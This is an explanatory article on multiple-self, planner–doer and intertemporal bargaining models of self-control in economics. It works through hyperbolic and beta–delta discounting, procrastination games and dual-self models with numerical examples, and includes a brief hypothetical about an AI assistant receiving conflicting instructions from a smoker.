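# Multiple-self, planner–doer and intertemporal bargaining models of internal conflict

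## Why describe one person as several agents?

Multiple-self models in economics, psychology and philosophy treat one person as two or more agents with different preferences. Researchers use them mainly to explain failures of self-control, such as overeating, putting off work, or drinking after deciding to stop. The idea is much older than the formal versions, which economists began to build in the 1950s. Plato compared the soul to a charioteer driving one well-behaved horse and one unruly one, and Adam Smith wrote of a struggle between the passions and an "impartial spectator".

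Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on bargaining and arms control, gave the example that later writers quote most. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), he described a man who grinds his cigarettes down the kitchen disposal, swearing never again to risk orphaning his children, and three hours later is out on the street looking for a shop that still sells cigarettes. Schelling wrote that people like this behave as if they had two selves, one who wants clean lungs and a long life and another who adores tobacco. He had pointed out in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978) that the "straight" self may be in command most of the time, but the wayward one needs only occasional control to spoil the plan.

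### What a single preference ordering leaves out

In standard economic theory, a person has one preference ordering, a ranking of all the options from best to worst, which changes only if the person's circumstances or information change. Economists represent the ranking by utility, a number for each outcome that is higher the more the person prefers it. The smoker is hard to fit into this scheme because neither ranking of smoking and abstaining explains both of his actions. If he ranks smoking tonight above abstaining, he had no reason to destroy a pack that he must now pay to replace. If he ranks abstaining above smoking, he has no reason to go out. Nor has he learned anything new about lung cancer in the past three hours that would change his ranking.

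Richard Thaler gave a milder example in his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth. As a graduate student, he put out a large bowl of cashews before a dinner party, saw his guests eat half of it, and hid the rest in the pantry. The guests, all economists in training, thanked him and then wondered why they were grateful. A basic axiom of economics is that people prefer more choices to fewer, since they can always turn down the extra option.

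Schelling thought that the standard theory copes perfectly well with tastes that vary with the hour. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), his Tanner Lectures, he used the example of a hotel room to distinguish this ordinary variation from real conflict. A traveller who knows that he will want to watch a film tonight makes sure that his room has a television. Another knows that he will want the same thing but wishes to prevent it, so he asks for a room without a television, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Only the second traveller is in conflict with himself, in Schelling's sense, and the models have to explain behaviour like his.

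Schelling called the study of how people cope with this "egonomics", from the Latin *ego* and the Greek *nomos*, management. He suggested that people manage their own later behaviour much as they manage someone else's. A parent ties mittens on a child who scratches in its sleep, and an adult with hives can do the same to himself. People put the alarm clock across the room, or hand their cigarettes to a friend. These are commitment devices, arrangements by which people restrict or penalise their own later choices. A commitment device need not serve the wiser self. As a boy, Schelling wanted to toughen himself for Antarctic exploration, so he resolved to sleep with one blanket too few. He made that decision each evening while warm, cursed it each night when he was cold, and made it again the next evening.

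### Discounting and preference reversal

Many of these conflicts involve delay. In the standard self-control choice, a person must pick between a smaller-sooner reward and a larger-later one. A discount function gives the present value of a reward as a function of its delay. Strictly, people discount utility, not money. Ericson and Laibson (2018) note in *Intertemporal Choice* that Frank Ramsey drew this distinction in 1928. Someone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r should be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, however impatient he is for pleasure, because he can exchange one sum for the other. The rewards in the example below are therefore amounts of utility.

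Exponential discounting takes off the same proportion of value for every unit of time:

V = A × δ^D

Here A is the size of the reward, D its delay in days, and δ (delta) a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, each further day of waiting removes a tenth of whatever value is left. This was the working model of most twentieth-century economics. In hyperbolic discounting, value is roughly inversely proportional to delay:

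V = A / (1 + kD)

The constant k measures impatience. Under this rule value falls steeply over the first few days and slowly after that.

Take k = 0.2 per day, and let the person choose between 50 on some date and 100 ten days after it. If the 50 is available now, it is worth 50, and the 100 is worth 100 / (1 + 0.2 × 10) = 33.3. The person takes the 50. Now put both rewards ten days further off. The 50 is worth 50 / 3 = 16.7 and the 100 is worth 100 / 5 = 20, so the person prefers to wait for the 100. To find where the preference flips, let t be the number of days until the 50 arrives and set the two values equal:

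50 / (1 + 0.2t) = 100 / (3 + 0.2t)

This gives t = 5. Six days ahead, the person plans to wait for the 100, but four days ahead plans to take the 50. This is a preference reversal, a switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as both draw nearer, with no new information.

| Days until the 50 arrives | Hyperbolic value of the 50 (k = 0.2) | Hyperbolic value of the 100 | Exponential value of the 50 (δ = 0.9) | Exponential value of the 100 |
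|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 17.4 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 20.6 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 34.9 |

An exponential discounter never switches. Divide the value of the 100 by the value of the 50, at any distance t:

(100 × δ^(t + 10)) / (50 × δ^t) = 2 × δ^10

The t cancels, so the comparison is the same at every date. With δ = 0.9 the ratio is about 0.70, and the person prefers the 50 whether it is ten days away or available now. With δ = 0.95 the ratio is about 1.20, and the person always waits. The dividing line is δ = 0.933. Exponential discounters, however impatient, do not overturn their plans merely because time has passed.

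George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has studied these reversals since the 1970s, asks audiences to make two choices. More than half of a room usually prefers a cheque for $100 that they can cash at once to one for $200 that they must hold for three years, but virtually everyone prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six. Scott-Kakures quotes this result in a review of Ainslie's 2001 book, *Breakdown of Will*. People answer both questions on the same day, so the demonstration doesn't show whether they would change their minds after waiting six years.

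Even a real preference reversal does not prove that a person contains several agents. Ericson and Laibson list other explanations. People may take the earlier reward because they doubt that the later one will arrive. Resisting temptation may also be unpleasant in itself, in which case a guest could prefer, both before and during dinner, that the cashews were in another room. That guest has one consistent ordering of whole situations, which include what is within reach as well as what gets eaten. Schelling doubted that discounting covered his own cases, since a man who ignores the remorse he will feel tomorrow morning would need a discount rate of something like 100 per cent an hour. Discounting therefore gives the theory of self-control a tractable example, but dividing the person into several agents needs some further justification, which differs from one kind of model to the next.

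### Three ways to divide a person

In models of successive selves, the person at each moment is a separate player, who controls only the present choice but cares about the later ones. In the example, the player ten days beforehand wants the 100, but the player on the day wants the 50 and chooses last. The economist Robert Strotz started this line of work in 1956, when he argued that anyone whose discounting is not exponential must take into account that their preferences will change. The most common version now is quasi-hyperbolic, or beta–delta, discounting, which multiplies everything after the present by an extra factor β on top of the usual discount factor δ for each period. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, so their players were different people. When David Laibson and others applied the formula to a single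 life, the players became a way to model one person at different times. Ericson and Laibson, for example, write of utility that "the same agent" feels in each period.

Schelling's smoker is closest to this group, but his two selves alternate in control, while each of Strotz's selves is in control only once. Schelling wavered over how literally to take these selves. In 1980 he disclaimed any philosophical depth and said he was not asking what the self is. In 1982 he again claimed only that people behave "as if" they had more than one self, but after considering lobotomy, castration and body chemistry, he wondered whether there was any reason to rule out that they literally had more than one.

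Thaler and Hersh Shefrin instead divided the person into two agents who exist at the same time. The planner cares about the person's whole life, and the doer cares only about current pleasure. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1977), the working paper behind their 1981 article, describes the approach as "modeling man as an organization". It borrows from the economics of the firm, in which a boss tries to get good behaviour from workers whose interests differ from hers. The planner can set rules, which act as commitments, or make the doer feel guilty, which reduces its pleasure. Thaler presented the model as a minimal departure from ordinary economics, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its account of his Nobel prize, likewise treated the individual's double nature as an assumption. Shefrin (2025) claims more for the model, calling the 1981 article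 the first formal economic model of a two-system approach to decisions and the start of a line of work that leads to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. On that reading, the planner and doer look more like a rough description of how people think than an assumption.

The agents in Ainslie's model are interests, motives that form around particular rewards and compete to control what the person does. The model has no planner. Scott-Kakures illustrates these interests with the journals of the novelist John Cheever, who woke at three in the morning disgusted by drink and reached for the whiskey every day at noon. An interest in drinking and an interest in a productive evening share some goals and conflict on others. Bargaining theorists call this relationship "limited warfare", and *What Is Picoeconomics?*, on Ainslie's website, applies the term to successive selves. On this account, willpower is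 a kind of truce. Ainslie (2012), in *Sophisticated Bargaining among Internal Interests*, calls the will "a bargaining situation, not an organ", and likens it to the restraint of the nations that did not use poison gas in the Second World War. He makes the most literal claim of these authors, because he thinks that the interests are real and that rewards select among them. He does not think they are little people or assign them to separate parts of the brain. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, objects to models that rely on brain centres with incompatible goals.

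### Which self speaks for the person

The philosopher and political scientist Jon Elster gave the subject its standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), which uses a story from Homer's *Odyssey* as a model of imperfect rationality. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to add more rope if he begs for release. He is not rational enough to trust himself near the Sirens, but he is rational enough to know this and act on it beforehand.

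The philosopher Bruno Verbeek points out a difficulty in the example. If the song left Ulysses's reasoning intact and changed only what he wants, then by the orthodox theory of rational choice it would be rational for him to steer for the rocks, since that is what he most prefers at the time. Elster advises a person who foresees such a change to treat it like a coming bout of weakness of will and use a commitment device. This is sensible advice for the Ulysses who is still on Circe's island, but it already puts his preferences ahead of those of the Ulysses at the mast.

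Ulysses also needs other people to carry out his plan. Elster later gave this more weight, observing in the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears as well as binding himself. Pelc (2026), in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, considers the episode from the rowers' point of view and asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

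The question assumes that one of the two standpoints deserves more trust. A standpoint within a person is an authoritative will if its preferences settle what the person wants when their standpoints disagree. Schelling thought that people have something like this in ordinary life, a "superself" that fairly weighs their breakfast moods against their evening ones. In cases of real conflict, he could find no such superself and no agreed way to weigh the rival preferences. Onlookers often choose a side easily, as when a drunk man asks for his car keys. But Schelling also mentions a dieter who is starving out of vanity and occasionally gives in to a good meal with friends, and a man who impulsively gives his overcoat to a shivering stranger. In these cases it is much less clear that the resolution reflects what the person wants and the lapse does not. Ericson and Laibson similarly write "present-focused"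 instead of the usual "present-biased" because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake.

Anyone who acts on another person's behalf faces this problem, including an AI assistant. Suppose the smoker tells the assistant at breakfast not to order him cigarettes, even if he asks later, and at eleven that night tells it to order a pack. He is sober and means what he says both times. If he has an authoritative will, the assistant has to find out which instruction expresses it. If he has none, following either instruction takes a side in his conflict, and the assistant needs another basis for choosing.

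## What happens when each present self plans against the next?

The successive-selves model began as a problem about spending. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955–56) imagined a person who must decide how fast to consume a fixed stock of wealth over a known span of time. Nothing is uncertain, and his tastes at each date are exactly as he expected. Strotz found that, in general, this person would not keep to his original plan if he were free to reconsider it.

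### When a plan survives reconsideration

Strotz separated two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. He might look forward to champagne next 26 September because that is his birthday, and this reason is as good in March as in August. He might also care less about it because it is months away, and this reason loses force as the date approaches. Strotz counted the birthday as part of the utility, u, of drinking champagne on that date. The discount weight, λ (lambda), depends only on distance from the present. On day τ (tau), the person ranks plans by adding up

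λ(t − τ) × u(c_t)

over all days t, where c_t is what he consumes on day t. As time passes, the whole schedule of weights slides forward with him.

Strotz used calculus to find which weights leave the plan intact, but the argument also works day by day:

1. In the best plan, the last pound of spending adds the same weighted utility on every day. Otherwise he could do better by moving a pound from one day to another. Only the ratios between the weights matter here, since doubling all of them would leave the best plan unchanged.
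2. Take two neighbouring days, s and s + 1 days ahead. Today the ratio of their weights is λ(s + 1) / λ(s).
3. Once day s arrives, it is the present and its neighbour is tomorrow, so the ratio is λ(1) / λ(0).
4. If the two ratios differ, he will want to move money between those days. He keeps to the plan only if they are equal, whatever the value of s.
5. Each extra day of distance must therefore multiply the weight by the same number, δ. With λ(0) set to 1, the weight D days ahead is δ^D, which is exponential discounting.

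In what Strotz called the "harmony case", a person divides his spending between 1957 and 1958 the same way whether he decides in 1956 or in 1957.

But consistent people need not be equally impatient about every year. Tyson (2007) explains in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* that exponential discounting is the only consistent rule among those in which the weight given to a year depends only on how far away it is. A person who cares much less about 1959 than about 1958, but almost as much about 1960 as about 1959, will also keep to his plans if he weighs those years the same way every year.

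### Strotz's two strategies

A person whose later selves would abandon the current plan, and who doesn't notice the problem, keeps replacing each plan with a new one. Strotz called such people spendthrifts. A person who does notice can try precommitment, Strotz's name for using a commitment device. Strotz took his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although being paid sooner would have earned him interest. He thought the supreme commitment device was perhaps joining the army, or else marriage. The US Army gave volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, and Strotz thought this enticed men who wanted the army's paternalism, but not right away.

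He was more puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, since people who don't know what they will want or be able to afford will also pay to keep their options open.

The other strategy is consistent planning, in which the person gives up the plan that looks best today and tries to find "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". As a short cut for calculating this plan, Strotz proposed replacing the person's true discount function with the exponential one that falls at the same rate at the present moment, then maximising as usual. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that this was a mistake. As Shefrin explains Pollak's reasoning, the best amount to spend now depends on what all the later selves will do with the remainder, and therefore on the discount function at every distance in time. Strotz had written that "the individual over time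 is an infinity of individuals", which he thought made the idea of consumer sovereignty meaningless. After Pollak's correction, economists began to work out how those individuals would affect one another.

### Beta–delta discounting and the exercise problem

Most of this later work uses the beta–delta formula. The person in period t ranks streams of utility by

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

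The weights run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The ratio of each weight to the one before it is βδ between the present and the next period, and δ between any two neighbouring future periods. If β is below 1, these ratios differ and the plan fails Strotz's test. If β equals 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting.

*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applies the formula from *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) to one person's internal conflict. The formula keeps the steep early fall of hyperbolic discounting and is nearly as easy to work with as the exponential rule.

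An example from Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, a set of lecture slides, shows how little it takes to produce a conflict. Exercise costs 6 units of utility on the day and brings a benefit of 8 the day after. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 1. On the eve, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so β halves both:

0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1

On the day itself, the cost is present and β halves only the benefit:

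−6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2

In the evening, the person decides to exercise the next day, but in the morning she decides against it. By then, exercising the following day is again worth +1, so she resolves to do that instead.

Her response depends on what she expects her later selves to do. A naive person believes that they will carry out her present wishes, so she joins a gym and never goes. A sophisticated person never exercises either, but she foresees this and saves the membership fee. A partly naive person knows that she has a present bias but underestimates it. In this example, she exercises on the day only if β is at least 0.75. If her true β is 0.5 and she believes it is 0.6, she correctly predicts that she won't exercise. If she believes it is 0.8, she wrongly expects to exercise and joins the gym.

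A sophisticated person would also accept a fine for staying at home. If she had to pay it on the spot, any fine above 2 would get her to exercise. A fine payable the next day would have to exceed 4, because β halves the weight she gives it too. In either case she would exercise, so she would never pay the fine.

### The game among the selves

Economists treat the successive selves as players in a game. Each self ranks outcomes by its own beta–delta sum and knows that later selves will do the same. The usual solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every self does what is best by its own standard in every situation, even those that never arise, given what later selves will do. This rules out plans that depend on a later self keeping a promise against its own preferences. If there is a last period, economists can find the equilibrium by backward induction. They work out what the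 last self will do, then what the self before it will do given that, and so on back to the present.

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) illustrate the method with a person who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the cost of writing rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13. The reward comes later and is the same whenever she writes the report, so only the costs differ. A time-consistent person, with β = 1, writes on the first Saturday and misses the worst film.

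Now let β = 0.5. On the fourth Saturday she must write the report. On the third, writing costs 8 and leaving it to the fourth feels like 0.5 × 13 = 6.5, so she would wait. On the second, a sophisticated person knows that waiting means writing on the fourth Saturday, so she compares 5 now with 6.5 and would write. On the first, she compares 3 now with 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so she goes to the cinema, knowing that she will write the report a week later.

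The naive person thinks she will behave like a time-consistent person from next week on, so each Saturday she expects to write the report the following Saturday.

| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, as the naive person sees it | Cost of waiting, as the sophisticated person sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (expects to write on Saturday 2) | 2.5 (will write on Saturday 2) |
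| 2 | 5 | 4 (expects to write on Saturday 3) | 6.5 (would write on Saturday 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (expects to write on Saturday 4) | 6.5 (would write on Saturday 4) |
| 4 | 13 | no choice | no choice |

The naive person puts off writing three times and misses the best film. The sophisticated person has identical preferences, but she writes on the second Saturday because she knows that she would put it off again on the third. The naive person waits that day because she expects to write the following Saturday.

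Self-knowledge can also leave a person worse off, as O'Donoghue and Rabin show by reversing the example. Suppose she has one free ticket to use on any of the same four Saturdays, so that the films are now rewards of 3, 5, 8 and 13. A time-consistent person waits for the last and best film. The naive person also plans to wait, but uses the ticket on the third Saturday, when 8 now beats 0.5 × 13 = 6.5. The sophisticated person knows that she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would compare 5 now with 0.5 × 8 = 4, and go. She foresees this as well, so on the first Saturday she compares 3 now with 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and uses her ticket on the worst film. She predicts her later selves' choices correctly, but as a result she gets 3, while the naive person gets 8.

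In their model, even a very slight present bias can do serious harm. When the costs come first, only naive people are at risk, because they can make the same small mistake over and over. In an example from Laibson's lecture, the cost of a project grows by half each day. To a person with β = 0.5, doing it tomorrow always seems to cost three-quarters as much as doing it today. If she is naive and has ten days, she does it on the tenth, when it costs over 25 times what it would have on the second. When the rewards come first, sophisticated people are the ones at risk, through the kind of unwinding that wasted the free ticket.

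If she is fully sophisticated, then on the same project she would wait on the day before the deadline, act on the day before that, and keep alternating like this back to the first day. Whether she begins on day 1 or day 2 therefore depends on whether the deadline is an odd or an even number of days away. Laibson calls this bizarre, though it becomes less so once the costs are uncertain. Many applied papers still assume full sophistication. Tyson complains that this became standard practice simply because economists described it as standard practice. O'Donoghue and Rabin think people are partly sophisticated and partly naive, since they join alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs but also keep overestimating how much willpower they will have tomorrow.

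### Golden eggs

Laibson's "Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting" (1997) applies the game to household saving. The title refers to the goose that laid golden eggs, which was valuable as long as its owner did not try to get all the gold at once. His consumer has a liquid asset that she can spend at any time and an illiquid one, such as a house or a pension, that she can sell or borrow against only by starting one period ahead. At the end of each period she decides how much to leave in liquid form. Her next self can spend at most that amount plus the next period's wages.

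She makes this decision patiently because next period and the periods after it all lie in the future, so β applies to them equally and drops out of the comparison. Each later self would like to spend more than its allowance but can't access the rest in time. Laibson proves that, as long as her income does not vary too much, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which every self after the first spends all the cash it has.

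No self can stop the next one from spending its wages, though, so spending rises and falls with pay even when the consumer is wealthy. Household data show a similar pattern, which the standard theory of saving has trouble explaining. The consumer might try to sign a contract that forces her to save part of next year's salary, but next year's self would want to renegotiate it, and American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties for breaking such a contract.

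Instant credit breaks the arrangement because it lets her borrow against the house immediately. Like Thaler's cashews, it is an option she may be better off without. In Laibson's calibration with β = 0.6, the consumer would need a one-off payment worth 9 per cent of a year's output to accept instant credit willingly, judging by her preferences at the time. With β = 0.8, the payment would be 1.6 per cent. If β is close enough to zero, the present self is so eager to spend that it welcomes the credit.

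Over two-thirds of the domestic assets of American households were illiquid at the end of 1994, which is consistent with the theory but has other possible explanations. Tyson observes that people buy houses for reasons other than keeping money away from themselves, and that tax-favoured pensions may reflect efforts by paternalistic governments and employers to steer savers, rather than savers' efforts to bind themselves. Laibson also concedes that his model wrongly predicts that people will have empty bank accounts after their spending for the period. He suggests that a need to keep cash for emergencies would explain the difference.

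### Worse by every self's own standard

Binding a later self usually helps one self at another's expense, but the equilibrium can also be bad for all of them. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example with β = 0.5 in which a person must do something exactly once, in one of three periods. Doing it in period 1 brings no pleasure and a cost of 1 a period later. Doing it in period 2 brings an immediate pleasure of 5 and a cost of 8 a period later. Doing it in period 3 brings a pleasure of 1 and no cost.

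If the choice reaches the second self, she acts, because acting is worth 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 to her and waiting is worth only 0.5. That outcome is worth 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5 to the first self, so she acts immediately instead, which is worth −0.5. She would have preferred to act in period 3, which is worth +0.5 to her. The second self, who bears a cost of 1 from the action in period 1, and the third, who misses a pleasure of 1, would also have preferred period 3. None of her selves ranks period 1 above period 3, but anyone who inferred her preferences from her choice would conclude that she does.

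Shefrin describes a decision tree by the economist Peter Hammond that has the same structure. Hammond used it to show that a sophisticated person's choices may fit no single ranking. Without period 2, she will wait for period 3, so an option that she never chooses changes her choice between the other two.

The problem also arises in ordinary saving. Suppose a person has £60 to spend over three periods, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and that utility is the natural logarithm of spending, so each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Each self then divides its money in proportion to the weights it gives the periods. The first self gives the three periods weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so it spends half. The second self gives its own period a weight of 1 and the third period 0.5, so it spends two-thirds of whatever it receives. The person therefore spends £30, then £20, then £10. The table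 shows how each self values this plan and two others, counting only the present and the future.

| Spending in periods 1, 2 and 3 | First self | Second self | Third self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 (consistent plan) | 6.05 | 4.15 | 2.30 |
| 30, 15, 15 (first self binds the others) | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.71 |
| 29, 19, 12 (both early selves hold back) | 6.08 | 4.19 | 2.48 |

Precommitment helps the first self and hurts the second. But if the first and second selves each spend 1 less, all three are better off than under the consistent plan. Planning alone can't achieve this, because each would gain from the other's restraint but can't rely on it. If the first self spends 29 and passes on 31, the second will spend two-thirds of that, about 20.7, and the first ends up slightly worse off than if it had spent 30. Foresight doesn't help either, since a naive person, who plans to spend 30, 15 and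 15 and then changes her mind, ends up spending the same amounts as a sophisticated one. Pollak found that the naive and sophisticated paths always coincide when utility is logarithmic.

Shefrin proves that under hyperbolic discounting, as in the example, there is always a plan that every self prefers to the consistent one, with the same total spending but less at every date before the last. Goldman (1979), in *Intertemporally Inconsistent Preferences and the Rate of Consumption*, had reached a similar result for a wider class of preferences, though he had to assume more about how later selves respond to earlier spending.

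### When the game has more than one equilibrium

Backward induction cannot start without a last period, and there may then be several equilibria. The exercise problem has no last period if the choice recurs every day forever, and setting δ = 0.9 keeps the sums finite. If no later self will ever exercise, exercising today is worth −6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 8 = −2.4. Today's self therefore refuses too, so never exercising is an equilibrium.

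Suppose instead that each self exercises if all the earlier ones did, and that after a single lapse nobody exercises again. Without present bias, each session is worth −6 + 0.9 × 8 = 1.2 on the day it takes place. To today's self, the sessions from tomorrow onwards are worth 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) × 1.2 = 5.4. Exercising today keeps those sessions going, so it is worth −2.4 + 5.4 = 3, while a lapse is worth 0. Always exercising is therefore also an equilibrium, and every self prefers it. If there were a known last day, this equilibrium would fail. The last self would refuse to exercise, so the self before it would have no later session to preserve and would refuse too, and so on back to the first.

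Laibson had found the same thing in a savings game with no last period, and suggested that it might serve as a model of willpower. He said it was unresolved which equilibrium a person would end up in. One response is to let each self react only to its present circumstances, such as its wealth, and not to how earlier selves behaved. But a savings game can still have more than one equilibrium under this restriction, as Per Krusell and Anthony Smith showed. In *Instantaneous Gratification* (2012), Harris and Laibson obtain a single equilibrium by shrinking the "present" to an instant and making the returns on savings random. Their selves also respond only to current wealth, so the model cannot include a rule like the exercise one, in which a single lapse changes what every later self will do.

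## How does a far-sighted planner restrain short-sighted doers?

In the game among successive selves, every self can gain if the early ones hold back, but none lasts long enough to make them do so. Thaler and Shefrin's 1981 article added a planner who lasts for the person's whole life, alongside a separate doer for each period. In their earlier working paper, Shefrin and Thaler presented this as Strotz's model with the means of control that Strotz had left out.

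### Willpower and rules

Only the doers consume anything. The planner's utility is a weighted sum of theirs:

U = λ(1) × Z_1 + λ(2) × Z_2 + … + λ(T) × Z_T

Z_t is the utility of the doer in period t, and λ(t) is the weight the planner gives to that period. The planner's preferences are consistent over time.

In the earlier example, a person has £60 to spend over three periods. A doer always enjoys spending another pound and doesn't care about later periods, so the first doer, left alone, would spend the whole £60. A planner that weighs the periods equally wants each doer to spend £20.

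The planner can use willpower to limit the doer's spending to a chosen amount, such as £20, for instance by making the doer feel guilty about spending more. In Shefrin's account, the planner applies just enough willpower for the doer's utility to peak at the chosen amount, and the doer stops there because spending more would lower its utility. But guilt lowers the doer's utility even when it stays within the limit. Since the planner's utility consists of the doers' utilities, guilt lowers the planner's utility too.

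The planner can also set a rule that limits the doer's spending. An employer who deducts pension contributions before payday enforces such a rule from outside. People keep internal rules, such as never spending capital, largely by habit. Rules save willpower but are rigid. A strict £20 limit, for example, would stop the doer from paying for an urgent repair that cost more.

Thaler and Shefrin compared the planner to the owners of a firm, who have the same two tools for restraining their managers. They can offer bonuses, which change what the managers find worth doing, or they can forbid any spending above a certain sum. The planner has less power than the owners, though, because it cannot motivate a doer that cares only about today by promising a bonus next year, and it cannot dismiss a doer that ignores the rules.

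In the planner–doer model, a workplace pension may raise a person's total saving because it keeps money away from the doer, and saving the same amount out of her pay would have taken willpower. In the standard theory, if her employer puts £100 into a pension, she can offset it by saving £100 less elsewhere.

### Temptation and mental accounts

The 1981 model had no variable for how tempting a particular sum of money is. *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1988) added one by drawing on mental accounting, the habit of sorting money into categories and treating each differently. Its model divides a household's wealth into current income, current assets and future income, and assumes that current income is the most tempting to spend and future income the least. The model therefore combines mental accounting with self-control, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences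 lists as separate contributions of Thaler's. The Academy links mental accounting to people's limited ability to work out a good plan, and self-control to their failure to carry it out.

Shefrin has since given the model an explicit formula. If the planner uses willpower to hold spending down to c, the doer's utility in his main example is

ln c − 0.15 × (m − c)^1.5

Here m is the most the doer could spend from its income. Spending m takes no willpower. Because the exponent is greater than 1, each extra unit saved takes more willpower than the one before.

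In the example, a person has a total income of 50 over three periods: young adulthood, middle age and old age. There is no interest, and the planner gives the periods equal weight. Under the standard theory, she should spend 16.67 in each period, regardless of when the money arrives.

| Income when young, middle-aged and old | Spending | Planner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 16.67, 16.67, 16.67 | 16.67, 16.67, 16.67 | 8.44 |
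| 12.5, 35.5, 2 (best plan) | 11.65, 33.88, 4.47 | 7.05 |
| 12.5, 35.5, 2 (equal spending, by willpower) | 16.67, 16.67, 16.67 | −4.14 |

When most of her income comes in middle age, equal spending would require her to save 53 per cent of it, and the effort would far outweigh the benefit of smoother spending. She instead saves 1.62 out of 35.5 and is poor in old age.

Shefrin also assumes that people lose some utility when they enter a new account. This loss discourages them from borrowing or drawing on savings, but someone who has already accepted it may as well take a large amount. In a variant of the example with a retirement income of 9.2, a young person who earns anything between 1.1 and 9 spends exactly what she earns. If her income falls just below 1.1, she borrows about 8.5 and her spending jumps to 9.6. She then has only 3.6 to spend in old age, since the rest of her retirement income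 goes towards the debt. Shefrin also suggests that some retired people with plenty of money still spend very little because a rule that helped them save has become too painful to break.

Shefrin thinks the planner–doer model describes people better than the game among successive selves does. Players in that game plan quickly and without effort, and they disagree with one another but have no inner struggle. People, in his view, mostly follow simple rules and use willpower only when the rules are not enough. He also cites Peter Maxted (2024) on the demand for illiquid assets, the golden eggs in Laibson's model. Maxted found that present-biased consumers have no reason to seek out such assets unless they have reached their borrowing limit, because locking money in a house does not restrain someone who can still spend on a credit card. But the result may not hold, Maxted says, for people who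 keep mental accounts or personal rules, as the people in Shefrin's model do.

Shefrin is defending his own model here, and part of his complaint also applies to it. His planner has to solve a difficult problem, which includes foreseeing that money saved now will tempt later doers. He concedes that few people look that far ahead, and treats the solution mainly as a guide to which rules of thumb are sensible. The model also has several willpower parameters for each account, which makes it easier to fit to whatever people do.

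### The dual-self model

Thaler and Shefrin had defined their model only for saving. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, built one that applies to other decisions, with a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. At any given moment both kinds of self enjoy the same things, but the short-run self ignores the future. Each period goes as follows:

1. The long-run self decides how much self-control to exert. This changes the short-run self's preferences for the period, at some cost in utility to them both.
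2. The short-run self takes whatever action it now likes best.
3. The action determines the situation at the start of the next period, when a new short-run self arrives and the long-run self decides afresh.

The short-run self's choice is easy to predict, so the long-run self can in effect pick any action if it is willing to pay for the self-control. The game therefore reduces to a single decision problem, which is to maximise the discounted sum of utility minus the costs of self-control. In the simplest version, the cost in each period is

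γ × (utility of the most tempting option − utility of the option taken)

where both utilities are those of the current period and γ (gamma) measures how hard self-control is.

With γ = 1 and logarithmic utility, the person with £60 has these options:

| Method of control | Spending in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Utility from spending | Cost of self-control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An account that releases £20 a period | 20, 20, 20 | 8.99 | 0 | 8.99 |
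| Self-control (best plan) | 30, 20, 10 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 7.60 |
| Self-control (equal spending) | 20, 20, 20 | 8.99 | 1.79 | 7.20 |

If she must rely on self-control, she spends £30, £20 and £10, the same amounts as the successive selves with β = 0.5. Fudenberg and Levine note a similar coincidence in one of their applications, where the two models agree whenever β = 1/(1 + γ). Someone who saw only her spending could not tell whether three selves had each pursued their own interests or one patient self had given way to avoid the strain of self-control.

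The models' predictions sometimes differ, however. In the earlier example, someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays, at a cost of 3, 5, 8 or 13. A sophisticated person with β = 0.5 writes it on the second Saturday. In the dual-self model with γ = 1, self-control doubles the cost on the first three Saturdays, to 6, 10 and 16. On the last she has no choice, so the cost stays at 13. She therefore writes the report on the first Saturday. If γ were above 3.33, she would wait for the last, but no value of γ would make her plan to write it on the second or third.

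The difference is that the long-run self takes full account of the self-control that writing on later Saturdays will also require. George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue pointed out that if the present long-run self ignored this later effort, the model would turn back into beta–delta discounting. In the £60 example, whether she counts it makes no difference, because with logarithmic utility the later effort depends on the share of her money she saves, not on the amount she has.

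The dual-self model also produces preference reversals without hyperbolic discounting. Suppose that γ = 1.5 and discounting is negligible. A person choosing between 50 now and 100 later takes the 50, because waiting is worth only 100 − 1.5 × 50 = 25. If both rewards are well in the future, neither tempts the present short-run self, so the long-run self can choose the 100 with no deduction for self-control.

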